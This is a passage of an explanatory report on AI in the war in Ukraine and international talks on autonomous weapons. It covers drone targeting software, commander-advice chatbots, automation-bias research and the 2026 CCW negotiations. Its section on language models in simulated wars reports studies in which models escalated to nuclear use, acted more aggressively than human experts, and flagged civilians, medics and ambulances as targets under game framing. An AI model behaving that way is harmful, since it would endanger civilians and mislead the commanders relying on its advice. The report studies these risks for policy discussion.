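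An automatic weapon can also fire at falling wreckage. In a 1989 exercise, a Phalanx on the USS El Paso hit a target drone and then fired at it again as it fell. Some rounds struck another American ship, the USS Iwo Jima, and killed an officer. The gun had attacked the right object both times but had no way to allow for the ship behind it.

### From the sky to the ground

In its forest tests, SkyFall used AI not only with the replica Shahed but also on small attack drones meant for ground targets. A pilot designated points near a moving green minivan, and the software shifted its aim onto the vehicle. Then team members walked around the clearing pretending to be Russians. The software found one of them, a man with the call sign Forest, locked on and waited for the pilot to order a strike or tell it to stand down.

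An interceptor couldn't do this straight away, because its network has been trained to recognise Shaheds against the sky. The developers would need footage of vehicles and people, and probably a different drone to carry the software. Ukraine has plenty of such footage and drones. The tracking, the steering and the order that the software waits for all work in much the same way.

This weakens the case for treating air defence as a safe exception. An army may have good reasons to adopt automatic launch and attack against drones, which carry no people, and its crews will get used to trusting these functions. The company that built the system can then offer them for use against targets on the ground. SkyFall's managers and Ukrainian commanders stress that a person must confirm before a kill, but Varenikova reported that this limit is now ethical rather than technological. A rule that allows autonomy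 only against drones would have to cover what the software may recognise and attack, and an update can change both without changing the interceptor's appearance.

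## Software that proposes decisions to commanders

In June 2026 Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, told Reuters that Ukraine and Russia could be fighting a "war of operating systems" in three to five years, if the war lasts that long. He expects AI systems to merge into a single network that oversees the battlefield, which would give the advantage to the side with more data and a better understanding of it (Hunder, *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare*, 2026).

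For now, Ukraine uses separate AI systems to fly drones at targets, help staffs plan operations and sort data on Russian missile attacks. Tsvok wants one system that recommends decisions at every level, from front-line units to strategic command, using data from the whole 1,200-kilometre front. In LB.ua's *The question is not how to achieve 100% autonomy* (2026), he compared it to a digital twin of the battlefield, a live model in which commanders could see the situation, plan an operation and work out which weapons to send. The next step would be to pass those plans to machines that can act autonomously on the ground.

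The early end of that forecast is 2029, two years later than the date in Zelenskyy's warning, but the two men were probably forecasting different things. Tsvok gave a date for a finished network, while Zelenskyy was warning about when AI might begin to make decisions, which doesn't require a network. His warning could come true in 2027 if a few brigade staffs accepted whatever a planning program proposed.

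Tsvok allows for exceptions to Ukraine's principle of keeping a human in the loop. He told LB.ua that a gun turret could work fully autonomously if the enemy was coming from a known direction and no friendly troops were in the area. He said the risks have to be managed if civilians might be there.

### How Delta turns drone video into targets

Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management system, already provides much of the foundation for such a network. Aerorosvidka, a group of volunteers who flew reconnaissance drones against Russian-backed forces in 2014, created it because their sightings reached the artillery through a chain of radio calls, and the target had often gone before anyone could fire. Delta began as a shared digital map. The army largely resisted it until the 2022 invasion and made it the standard system by the summer of 2025, according to *Ukraine’s Most Potent Weapon*, a New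 York Times report from command posts on the eastern front (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026).

James Andreasen, a US Army helicopter instructor who spent six months with the American command that supports Ukraine, described the process in Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works*. It goes roughly like this:

1. Reconnaissance drones send live video to Vezha, Delta's video module. An operator selects the feeds that matter to the unit, perhaps 30 at once.
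2. An AI platform called Avengers searches the connected feeds, mainly for vehicles and military equipment. When it detects a probable vehicle, an alert flashes beside the feed.
3. A person looks at the picture and labels the object only as precisely as the evidence allows, for example "howitzer", "car" or "unknown".
4. That person publishes the object to a shared map layer with its coordinates, the time, the picture and a user name. Other units can see it at once, and analysts can correct it or add to it.
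5. The commander responsible for the area decides whether to attack it, and with what. Higher headquarters have usually delegated this authority in advance.
6. A crew attacks and records the result, so the next unit can see what has already happened to the target.

Delta also has a module called Target Hub, where units build target lists and assign strikes on the map, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI war room just got real* (2025).

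Software helps to find and identify the target, and people choose it and approve the attack. Two people may check the target, one who labels it and one who orders the strike, but the second check partly depends on the first. A commander who sees a howitzer on the map can open the picture behind it, but under pressure may trust the label without opening it. Andreasen wrote that an old coordinate or a weak identification can send a drone that works perfectly to the wrong place. His warnings about Delta are more credible because he wants the US Army to buy it.

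The New York Times reporters watched the process being used to target a Russian soldier. On the screens, green frames marked Russian equipment, blue frames marked Ukrainian forces, and orange frames marked objects that could be either. A red frame appeared around the soldier as he ran along a tree line. A duty officer logged his coordinates, which put a marker on the map, and within minutes three attack drones were closing in. The first missed, so the officer passed the location and the video to drone teams from two other units.

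The defence ministry has published figures for the volume of this activity, most recently in *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* (2026). An older figure, for the number of detections, comes from Vialko's *Ukrainian Armed Forces identify 12,000 targets weekly using AI*.

| What the ministry counts | Reported number | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Video streams in Delta, 2026 | more than 75,000 a day | 52 a minute |
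| New objects on the map, 2026 | more than 8 million a month | 3 a second |
| Automatic detections by Avengers, 2024 | 12,000 a week | 1 every 50 seconds |
| Confirmed drone strikes, June 2026 | 200,218 | 1 every 13 seconds |

The strikes include enemy drones shot down. Crews earn points for strikes they record, so some of the growth since January, when the total was 105,798, may come from better record-keeping. Still, troops add about 40 objects to the map for every strike, or three a second, which is more than anyone can consider. A program that sorted the map by importance would therefore strongly influence target selection, even if a person approved every attack.

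It is unclear how much of the video the AI searches. Janes reports that a detection system trained on the Avengers Labs platform processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. If the ministry counts streams the same way in both figures, that is less than 5% of the video in Delta. The ministry says that Avengers identifies 70% of the enemy vehicles and equipment visible in the video it processes, and takes about 2.2 seconds for each. The 70% figure leaves out false alarms, such as tractors marked as tanks, and the people reviewing the alerts would need to know how many there are.

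A battalion chief of staff in the Khartiia Corps told the New York Times that the time between a unit's report of an enemy position and the first artillery rounds used to be at least 20 minutes and is now three to five. (NV's *Ukraine cuts drone strike loop to 3–5 minutes* applies this to drone strikes, but he was talking about artillery.) This is one officer's estimate, but a cut of at least 75% is plausible because a shared map removes most of the radio calls. The map and the delegated authority probably account for more of the saving than AI does, since he measures from the report, after somebody has found the target.

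Tsvok doesn't yet know how much AI contributes either. When LB.ua asked in June how his centre would measure it, he said the centre was still working on that with the units. He mentioned the speed of the kill chain and the accuracy of strikes as measures, but neither would show how often an officer had looked at a proposal and refused it.

### Programs that propose a plan

Avengers proposes objects for people to look at. Ukraine is now testing programs that propose what to do about them.

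Tsvok's centre is building SPECTR, which works like a chatbot connected to Delta and other military software. In August 2026 he told the New York Times that commanders would soon be able to try it when planning attacks. By 25 September, two days after Zelenskyy's speech, several combat units were testing it, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s New SPECTR AI Platform Aims to Outsmart Russian Forces*. The government-backed outlet reported that it looks for patterns in battlefield data, recommends plans, predicts what Russian forces will do and takes over routine paperwork. (Delta has another AI assistant, but that one only explains how to use the software.)

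The armed forces' Central Research Institute presented a similar program, Marichka, in July. The institute's head, Colonel Yurii Kliat, said that brigade and higher headquarters currently need 6 to 12 hours to decide on a combat action, according to hromadske's *Ukrainian military unveils its own AI system, Marichka* (2026). The process involves about 20 documents. Marichka would calculate the balance of forces, required resources and likely losses, and let a commander decide within minutes, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine's new Marichka AI targets the one layer of its war stack*. ForUA's *В Україні створили ШІ для потреб армії* (2026) notes that the commander would still make the final decision.

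If officers need hours to read 20 documents and work out the likely losses, a commander who approves Marichka's answer after five minutes has not checked it against the documents. The commander may still notice an obviously foolish plan, such as an attack across a bridge that no longer exists, but would probably miss a loss estimate that was half what it should be. Staff officers who spend all night on a plan can also tell the commander why they rejected the alternatives. Tsvok recognises part of this problem, since he told LB.ua that AI systems for paperwork must be able to justify and explain their outputs.

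Time magazine reported in early 2024 that Ukraine's military had begun using software from the American company Palantir to analyse intelligence and plan operations, according to The Insider's *General AI* (2026). Palantir describes Gotham, one of its main products, as an "AI-powered kill chain". Gotham combines data from satellites, sensors, radar and other sources, and searches for links between events, objects and people.

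So far, most of these programs seem to respond only when an officer asks. Ukraine's deputy commander-in-chief wants AI agents that also analyse the battlefield in real time and offer recommendations unprompted, according to Ukrinform's *Deputy commander-in-chief of AFU* (2026). Such an agent would have more influence than a chatbot because it would determine which problems commanders consider, as well as suggest solutions.

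Software already filters much of what commanders see. In Ukrainian analysis of sound and text, including intercepted Russian messages, AI replaces 99% of the human labour, according to CSIS. Reviewers see only what the software puts forward, so they can't question an intercept that it discarded. Yurii Fedorenko, who commands a Ukrainian drone brigade, said in September that the volume of battlefield data had outgrown what people can analyse alone, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months*. He is probably right, so commanders will continue to need the software.

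Russia is also developing AI for command. In 2025 its military began systematically collecting drone video, pilots' telemetry and strike results, which it links to individual pilots to train AI, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*. In January 2026 it was preparing to deploy Svod, which combines satellite, aerial and other intelligence to support tactical commanders' decisions. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Is Rolling Out an AI Command System Called Svod*, which relies on an analysis in Forbes, describes the system as a response to slow, rigid command and a shortage of experienced junior officers. Inexperienced officers have less basis for disagreeing with the software, so an army that adopts it to make up for their inexperience may check its proposals less. A senior Ukrainian air defence commander also told Reuters in April that he was worried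 about Russia's growing use of AI to plan missile and drone attacks on cities.

Other countries are adopting similar software. Germany is set to become the first NATO country to use Delta, as Mukhina reported in *Germany set to be first NATO country to use DELTA* (2026), though it won't get Ukraine's combat data.

### How well people check a machine's proposals

Human approval is a real check only if people notice when the software is wrong. No public experiment seems to have tested Delta's reviewers, so the best evidence comes from other people doing comparable tasks.

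*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali, Khawaja and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI that covered checking its output. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult a language model's recommendations. For half the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for the doctors whose recommendations were all correct. Some of the gap may come from the loss of good advice, because the trial had no group that worked without AI. But the errors still affected the diagnoses, even though the doctors were trained and free to ignore the software. A brigade commander reading a plan from SPECTR is in a similar position, probably with less time and more noise.

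Holbrook, Holman, Clingo and colleagues found a larger effect in two experiments with 558 people, reported in *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024). Participants saw a quick series of aerial pictures, each with a symbol that marked the people in it as enemies or civilians. One picture then came back without its symbol, and participants had to say whether it showed enemies or civilians and whether to fire a missile. After they answered, a robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they changed their minds in 58% of cases in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Their first choices were right about 70% of the time, but accuracy fell to about 50% after the robot's advice.

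This was a hard memory test, and most participants were students or online volunteers. Someone who barely remembers a picture has a decent reason to listen to a second opinion, and deferring to the robot did harm only because its advice was worthless. A Delta reviewer can replay the video instead of relying on memory. Still, most participants deferred to the robot even though they had seen each picture's symbol themselves.

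Knowledge of AI seems to help people use its advice well, but only past a certain point. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either an AI or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly reluctant to follow its advice. People who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. If soldiers behave the same way, half a day of training on a new program may be worse than none. But the participants were members of the public answering a survey with no lives at stake.

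Better software can also make people check less. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested this with 181 professional recruiters in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022). Recruiters who received high-quality AI recommendations put in less effort and judged CVs less accurately than those who knew their AI was worse. The same could happen with Avengers. Suppose it sends a reviewer 1,000 alerts and 50 are wrong. A reviewer who accepts every alert will be right 95% of the time and may never find out about the 50 errors, since a burnt farm truck looks much like a burnt army truck. A careful reviewer who catches four errors in five will let ten through. If a new version makes only ten errors, the reviewer has even less reason to look closely, and if they stop checking, ten false targets will still end up on the map.

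### Twenty-second reviews in Gaza

The best-known wartime account of hurried approval is *'Lavender'*, which the journalist Yuval Abraham published in +972 Magazine in April 2024. It is based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They described a program called Lavender that used surveillance data on most of Gaza's population to rate how likely a person was to belong to an armed group. In the first weeks of the war, the program marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.

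According to these officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred names, found Lavender about 90% accurate, and then approved wide use of its lists. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man, and added nothing except a "stamp of approval". The army often attacked the men at home at night, with their families there.

One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could approve 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. At an hour each, the same work would take about 18 years. An army that generates targets this fast needs either hundreds of reviewers or very short reviews.

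The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the military's own rules. The officers were anonymous, and no outsider has measured how long the reviews took. The two accounts are partly compatible, since an army can require an independent examination in its orders while officers under pressure spend 20 seconds on it.

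A short review is more likely to be enough when Ukraine uses Delta. Twenty seconds may be enough to see that an object in a clear video is a tank, but it can't be enough to establish from phone records and contacts that a particular man is a fighter. Delta's targets are also mostly near the front, where there are fewer civilians than in a block of flats. The difference shrinks when the target is a person, because a figure in poor thermal video may be a soldier or a villager who refused to leave. Almost 240,000 of the 820,000 engagement reports that Delta collected over a year concerned enemy personnel.

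The defence ministry could measure how good its reviews are. Delta already records who published an object and when, so if the ministry also keeps the alert times, it could calculate how long people spend on each alert and how many they reject. A low rejection rate could mean either excellent software or careless reviewers. Airports test their screeners' attention by occasionally showing them a false X-ray image of a weapon in a bag and counting how many they catch. An army could put false alerts into a training copy of Delta, or into the live system if it removed them before anyone could attack. The share that reviewers caught would be much better evidence of human control than any official promise.

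### Language models in simulated wars

Marichka works on a principle similar to ChatGPT's, and SPECTR is essentially a chatbot, so experiments in which language models make military decisions are somewhat relevant to both.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran one of the largest of these simulations. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, lead rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model chose from actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, and no model ever surrendered. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained when games had no deadline and much more aggressive when they did.

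The 95% figure is weak evidence about Ukraine, because Payne built the scenarios around nuclear crises and gave the models the final decision, whereas SPECTR advises an officer on conventional operations. The models may also have treated the scenarios as a game in which nobody dies. Newer models have since replaced these three and may behave differently. The effect of the deadline is more relevant, because commanders use this software when they are short of time.

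*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts. The experts played in teams through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and the models simulated the same teams. The models agreed with the experts on much of the broad strategy but differed on individual actions, and were sometimes more aggressive. Changes to the scenario also strongly affected their answers. This is better evidence than a game with no human players because it shows that the models departed from what experienced people would do. It can't show whose choices were right, because nobody knows how such a crisis would end.

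A test from November 2026 is closer to target selection. Militarnyi's *AI Against the Rules of War* (2026) reports that the American company Vals AI found that leading AI systems had flagged civilians, medical staff and ambulances as targets. In one comparison, 14 systems marked targets in the same AI-generated picture twice, once after a prompt described it as a realistic scene with wounded people and medics, and once after a prompt called it a computer game. The result counts against using an ordinary chatbot to pick targets, but it can't be transferred to Avengers, because these were general systems tested on an artificial picture and Avengers' developers trained it on real drone video.

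Simulations like these can show which details change a program's advice, but not how often that advice would cause a disaster in a real war. Before relying on SPECTR, a brigade's officers could run a similar test by giving it a past battle, then changing a detail that shouldn't matter, such as how urgently they phrase the request. If the recommended attack also changed, they would know not to approve its plans within minutes.

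## Rules on human control in Geneva and Washington

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, already covers a commander who follows SPECTR's advice and a unit that launches a drone to find its own targets. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, Reuters, 2026) reports that states agree the law applies to autonomous weapons, but that hardly any binding rules are specific to them. States disagree about whether the general law is enough.

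Most of the rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that binds both Russia and Ukraine. (The United States never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as custom.) Four duties matter most here:

- Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objects, never civilians or their property.
- Proportionality means not attacking if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain.
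- Precautions include checking that the target is military, choosing weapons that spare civilians, and calling off an attack that turns out to be wrong.
- An army must not attack anyone who has clearly surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight.

### Why the law names no human decision-maker

None of these rules requires a human to choose the target. The diplomats who wrote them in 1977 had little reason to require it, because hardly any weapon could choose its own. The rules mostly cover whom an army may attack and how much harm is too much, so a machine that always stayed within those limits would arguably break none of them. The law has also long allowed weapons that go off without anyone deciding at that moment. A soldier who lays an anti-tank mine, for example, doesn't know which vehicle will drive over it. Governments wrote separate treaties when they wanted tighter limits on mines.

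The best argument that the law assumes a human decision-maker comes from the rule on precautions, which places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Only people can owe a legal duty, so some person has to be planning or deciding. But the rule doesn't specify how much they must decide. A commander who sends ten drones into a field to kill whatever is there has decided on an attack without choosing each target.

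Whether the drones are used lawfully therefore depends largely on what counts as one attack. If the launch is the attack, the commander can lawfully send the drones after studying the area and weighing the likely harm. If each strike is a separate attack, someone should have checked each target, and near Bakhmut nobody could. The protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, which fits either reading. Armies already treat an artillery barrage as a single attack, but the comparison weakens the longer and more widely a drone searches.

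New rules would make much more difference in some cases than in others. The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia flew to a petrol station that its operators had chosen. Unless that station was supplying the army, attacking it was unlawful whether a person or a program picked out the propane tank. A soldier who surrenders five minutes after a drone's launch is a harder case, because the unit that launched it may have done everything the law required beforehand. A new rule could protect him by requiring that someone be able to stop the drone, or by banning autonomous attacks on people.

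### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

States have discussed such rules since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states. Members add a separate protocol to the convention for each kind of weapon. It has five so far, including ones on mines and blinding lasers.

Support has grown for a two-part approach. UNRIC, the UN's information centre for western Europe, describes it as a ban on systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law and strict regulation of all others to keep them under meaningful human control. The ban would cover a drone whose software attacks more or less at random. A drone that can reliably recognise tanks would remain legal, but the army using it might have to limit its area and search time, keep a person watching, and store its logs.

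The regulated group would probably be much larger than the banned one. Few armies want a weapon that can't identify its targets, and the law already forbids indiscriminate weapons. The ban would matter more if it also covered autonomous drones that target people. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has argued for banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict.

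Between 2024 and 2026 a group of government experts tried to turn the two-part approach into a text. According to its UN agenda, it had to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". It could therefore draft the contents of a treaty, but couldn't decide that they would become one. In 2026 it met for only two weeks, one in March and one that ended on 4 September.

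The experts agreed on a description of the weapons, which the legal scholar Aurel Sari analysed in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). It covers a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Because the test is what the system can do, a drone like the one in the Swedish trial would probably count even with a pilot standing by. An interceptor that destroys Shaheds by itself might not count, since a Shahed has nobody on board to be killed.

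Sari's main worry is about networks. A draft from June 2026 described the technology as "functionally integrated", while the final version has parts "operating together". The chair of the talks said the two phrases meant the same thing. Sari doubts this, because parts can operate together even if nobody designed them as a single weapon. If Ukraine connected Delta to drones that attack without approval, the camera on a reconnaissance drone and the program that labels its pictures might both become parts of an autonomous weapon under the new wording. Each might then need the legal review that Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons. Sari doesn't think such broad coverage is necessarily a flaw, but he isn't sure the experts intended it.

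### The last day of the September session

A majority of states at the final session supported the draft. In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) had called the definition essential, asked states not to weaken it, and supported keeping the draft's prohibitions. The United States and Russia then proposed late changes and deletions, two diplomats told Reuters during the talks.

Three weeks later, The Washington Post reported what American and Russian diplomats had removed from the text. They spent nearly 15 hours revising it on the last day in a closed meeting, with the UN's cameras off and observers from campaign groups sent out, according to a summary by the Indian news agency IANS, *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). Each country brought a team of about ten lawyers, nearly twice the size of other delegations, and smaller teams couldn't keep up, according to NV's summary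 of the same article, *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026).

| Subject | Earlier draft | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| How the weapon behaves | must work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way | deleted |
| Ethics | users must take ethical considerations into account | deleted |
| Targets that AI identifies | a human must review them before an attack | deleted |
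| Understanding a decision afterwards | "explainability" and "traceability" | deleted |
| Stages covered | included design and development | references to both deleted |
| Law that applies | international law | international humanitarian law |

The Post reported the first three changes, and the campaign group Human Rights Watch listed the other three. Many outlets repeated the story within a day, including the Chinese state agency Xinhua (Tan, 2026, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*), but they all relied on the Post. The Post's evidence was fairly good. It had three anonymous sources and had seen documents, and Reuters had independently reported late changes by the same two countries.

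The most important loss was probably the clause on human review. Read literally, it would have required a human in the loop whenever AI identified a military target, which would have ruled out most uses of autonomous weapons. It would also have covered software that only proposes targets. But an army could have satisfied it with very short reviews, like the 20-second ones that Israeli officers described in Gaza, unless the text had also said how careful a review must be.

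"Predictable" mattered because the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons with unpredictable effects depends on that idea. One could defend the deletion by arguing that no weapon is fully predictable and that opponents could use such a vague word against any system that learns from data. Those would be good reasons to define the word, perhaps by setting a test that a weapon must pass, but weaker reasons to delete it.

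The United States argues that humanitarian law already provides a framework for how armies fight, so states need something more like guidelines than a treaty. Russia, India and Turkey share this position, according to Le Poidevin. A senior diplomat told her that the American position had hardened over the previous six months, and two others said Washington had formally approached at least six countries for support. Russia's mission in Geneva did not comment, and neither government answered the Post.

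There is a reasonable case for the American view. Russia may already have broken the existing rules at the petrol station, and a new treaty wouldn't make it more likely to comply. The existing rules are also general, so they apply to every new weapon without years of talks. But they let each army decide how much checking is enough, and an army under pressure will tend to require little.

Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told the Post that the weaker text could let machines make life-and-death decisions without human control, leading to more civilian harm and less accountability. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026), from the South Korean broadcaster SBS, reports her saying that the United States had also favoured voluntary guidelines over binding rules in talks on cyber weapons and space.

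The final report still says that compliance with the law requires human judgement and control, and it restricts systems that can't operate within the rules. The experts adopted it by consensus, so Russia and the United States accepted these provisions. Sari called the report a significant diplomatic breakthrough, despite his doubts about the definition.

### What the November conference decided

The report went to a review conference of all the CCW's members, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. About 50 states led by Ireland wanted three negotiating sessions in 2027, totalling 25 days, and a draft protocol before the end of that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. In September 2026 Zelenskyy had warned that AI might begin to make battlefield decisions as early as 2027, the same year these states wanted the draft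 finished.

Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. According to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), the United States then proposed five years of talks, which would have run until 2031, on optional guidelines. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reported that Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, and blocked formal negotiations all week, so delegates talked informally.

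Magnus Løvold followed the wording as it changed. He works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, so his opinion of the outcome is predictable, but the phrases he recorded fit the decision that other outlets reported. This is how the central sentence changed, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*:

| When | Text under discussion |
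|---|---|
| Earlier in the week | negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Later that night | "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2.00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
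| Saturday, by 3.30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Even the 2.00 version no longer promised a treaty, because the "instrument" it mentioned could be a set of guidelines. Russia still reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". The head of its delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given him no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. This is the closest thing to a Russian explanation in the accounts of that night, but it doesn't explain why Moscow didn't want him to agree.

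The conference announced the deal at 4.30 on Saturday morning. A group of government experts will work on the instrument and report back in 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report. It is a small advance, because the experts' task has changed from formulating elements of an instrument to elaborating the instrument itself. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

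Most states wanted more than this. By August over 70 states, 66 of them CCW members, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the coalition's count halfway through the conference. The two counts measure slightly different things, so the rise may be smaller than it looks. Even 127 states in favour would not have been enough, because the CCW decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

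Besides Russia and the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also opposed binding rules, two EU diplomats told Stanciuc. France and Germany had joined the October call for a strict negotiating mandate, but in November France proposed a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. They may have softened their position to find something Russia could accept, but they still didn't get negotiations.

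Ukraine hardly appears in the accounts of the conference, even though its president had asked the General Assembly for global rules a year earlier. States decided by consensus, so there was no vote to show where Ukraine stood. It was not among the seven countries that led the push for a treaty within a year (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama). Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), another summary of the Guardian's reporting, mentions Ukraine only among the European and NATO states.

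### The Secretary-General's deadline and other routes to a treaty

António Guterres wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. In late August, he and the ICRC's president appealed to states to start negotiating and said the world was dangerously close to letting machines pick out people as targets, according to Digi.no's *FN og Røde Kors advarer mot «drapsroboter»*. The Associated Press describes his 2026 deadline as one for launching negotiations. States have neither begun negotiations nor agreed on a treaty. Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

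Løvold argues that governments serious about a treaty must now negotiate it outside the CCW. After the CCW failed to ban anti-personnel mines in the 1990s, a group of states led by Canada negotiated a ban outside it, and another group did the same for cluster munitions in 2008. No single country could block either treaty.

But the countries that most need to be bound by a treaty can refuse to join it. Russia and the United States never joined the mine ban. Ukraine did, but in June 2025 Zelenskyy signed a decree to withdraw because Russia was using the mines and Ukraine was not allowed to. A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia could put Ukraine in the same position. Supporters reply, correctly, that the mine ban still led most of the world's armies to give up the weapon and made the others more reluctant to use it, but it worked best in countries that weren't being invaded.

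The UN General Assembly could also start negotiations, since it decides by majority. In December 2024 it passed a non-binding resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. The United States supported that resolution, but in November 2025 it joined Russia in voting against a similar text in a General Assembly committee. A majority would almost certainly support negotiations, but it would probably not include the main builders of these weapons.

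### Who answers for a machine's mistake

Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told NPR that the commander remains accountable for making sure force is lawful, and that "you cannot hold a machine accountable for a violation of the law". Few governments would disagree with her, but there is a dispute about whether a court could convict the commander.

In the case of the surrendering soldier, a prosecutor would normally have to show that someone meant to attack a protected person or knew that it would happen. The commander who sent the drone correctly believed that only enemy soldiers were in the area. The programmer wrote the recognition software months earlier and knew nothing about that trench. Military law also punishes commanders who let their subordinates commit crimes, but a drone is not a subordinate and can't commit a crime. Perhaps no individual is guilty of the soldier's death,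 even though the law protected him.

Under Additional Protocol I, a state is still responsible for the acts of its armed forces and may have to pay compensation, whether or not anyone meant to break the law. In principle, this closes part of the accountability gap, but governments rarely pay such compensation to an enemy's soldiers, and a payment years later does little to make a commander more careful.

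Defenders of the existing law can point out that many deaths in war send nobody to prison. An artillery crew that kills a man who has just raised his hands, for example, has usually committed no crime. The comparison is a good one for a drone that searches an empty field for a minute. It is less convincing for a drone that searches for an hour, because the commander chose to give up the ability to stop it and could foresee that someone might surrender in that time. A rule against recklessly launching such a drone would cover the commander but not the artillery crew.

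León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a researcher at a Dutch law institute, thinks the talks have neglected this problem. Asser Institute's *[Op-ed] “AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026) summarises his view that most of the debate is about keeping humans in control, and that current proposals don't say how to enforce the law when human control is absent. He uses the Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia attacks as examples. The Bakhmut example still rests on one supplier's account, but the argument would hold even if that attack had never happened.

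The September deletions made enforcement harder. To convict a commander of recklessness, a prosecutor would need to know what the software was set to look for, what it detected and the confidence level it assigned to each detection. Traceability would have meant keeping that information, and explainability would have meant being able to interpret it. Without them, nobody can check a commander's claim that the software was at fault.

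Hinds also told NPR that letting an algorithm decide who lives and dies crosses a moral line, and that better technology can't fix this. Someone who holds that view would support a ban on autonomous attacks on people, even if the drones kept perfect records and made fewer mistakes than soldiers do. Someone worried only about accountability might accept such drones under regulations that made the person who launched them answer for the result.

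### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The main text in Washington is Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons. The department first issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". The definition includes weapons that a person supervises and can override.

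The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a human in the loop, meaning a person who approves each attack, though many people believe it does. In a paper for the Geneva talks in 2018, the US government explained that "appropriate" is a flexible term and that human judgement means broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not necessarily manual control of it. By that standard, a commander who picks the area and the time limit and then lets the drone choose the target may have exercised enough judgement.

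The confusion is understandable, because American officials often talk about keeping humans in the loop. The United States also promised in its 2022 nuclear policy to keep a human in the loop for decisions about using nuclear weapons.

The directive's main safeguard is a review by senior officials. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before the military starts formal development, and officials at the same level must approve it again before troops receive it. They check, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and will stop or request an operator's input if it can't. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for an urgent military need.

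Some weapons don't need the review. If American forces used the weapons described earlier, the directive would probably treat them like this:

| Weapon | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Lupynis drone, with a target that the pilot picks | semi-autonomous | no |
| Phalanx gun, defending a ship with its crew watching | supervised autonomous, for defence | no |
| ALMA drone from the Swedish trial | supervised autonomous, for attack | yes |
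| Bakhmut drones | autonomous | yes |

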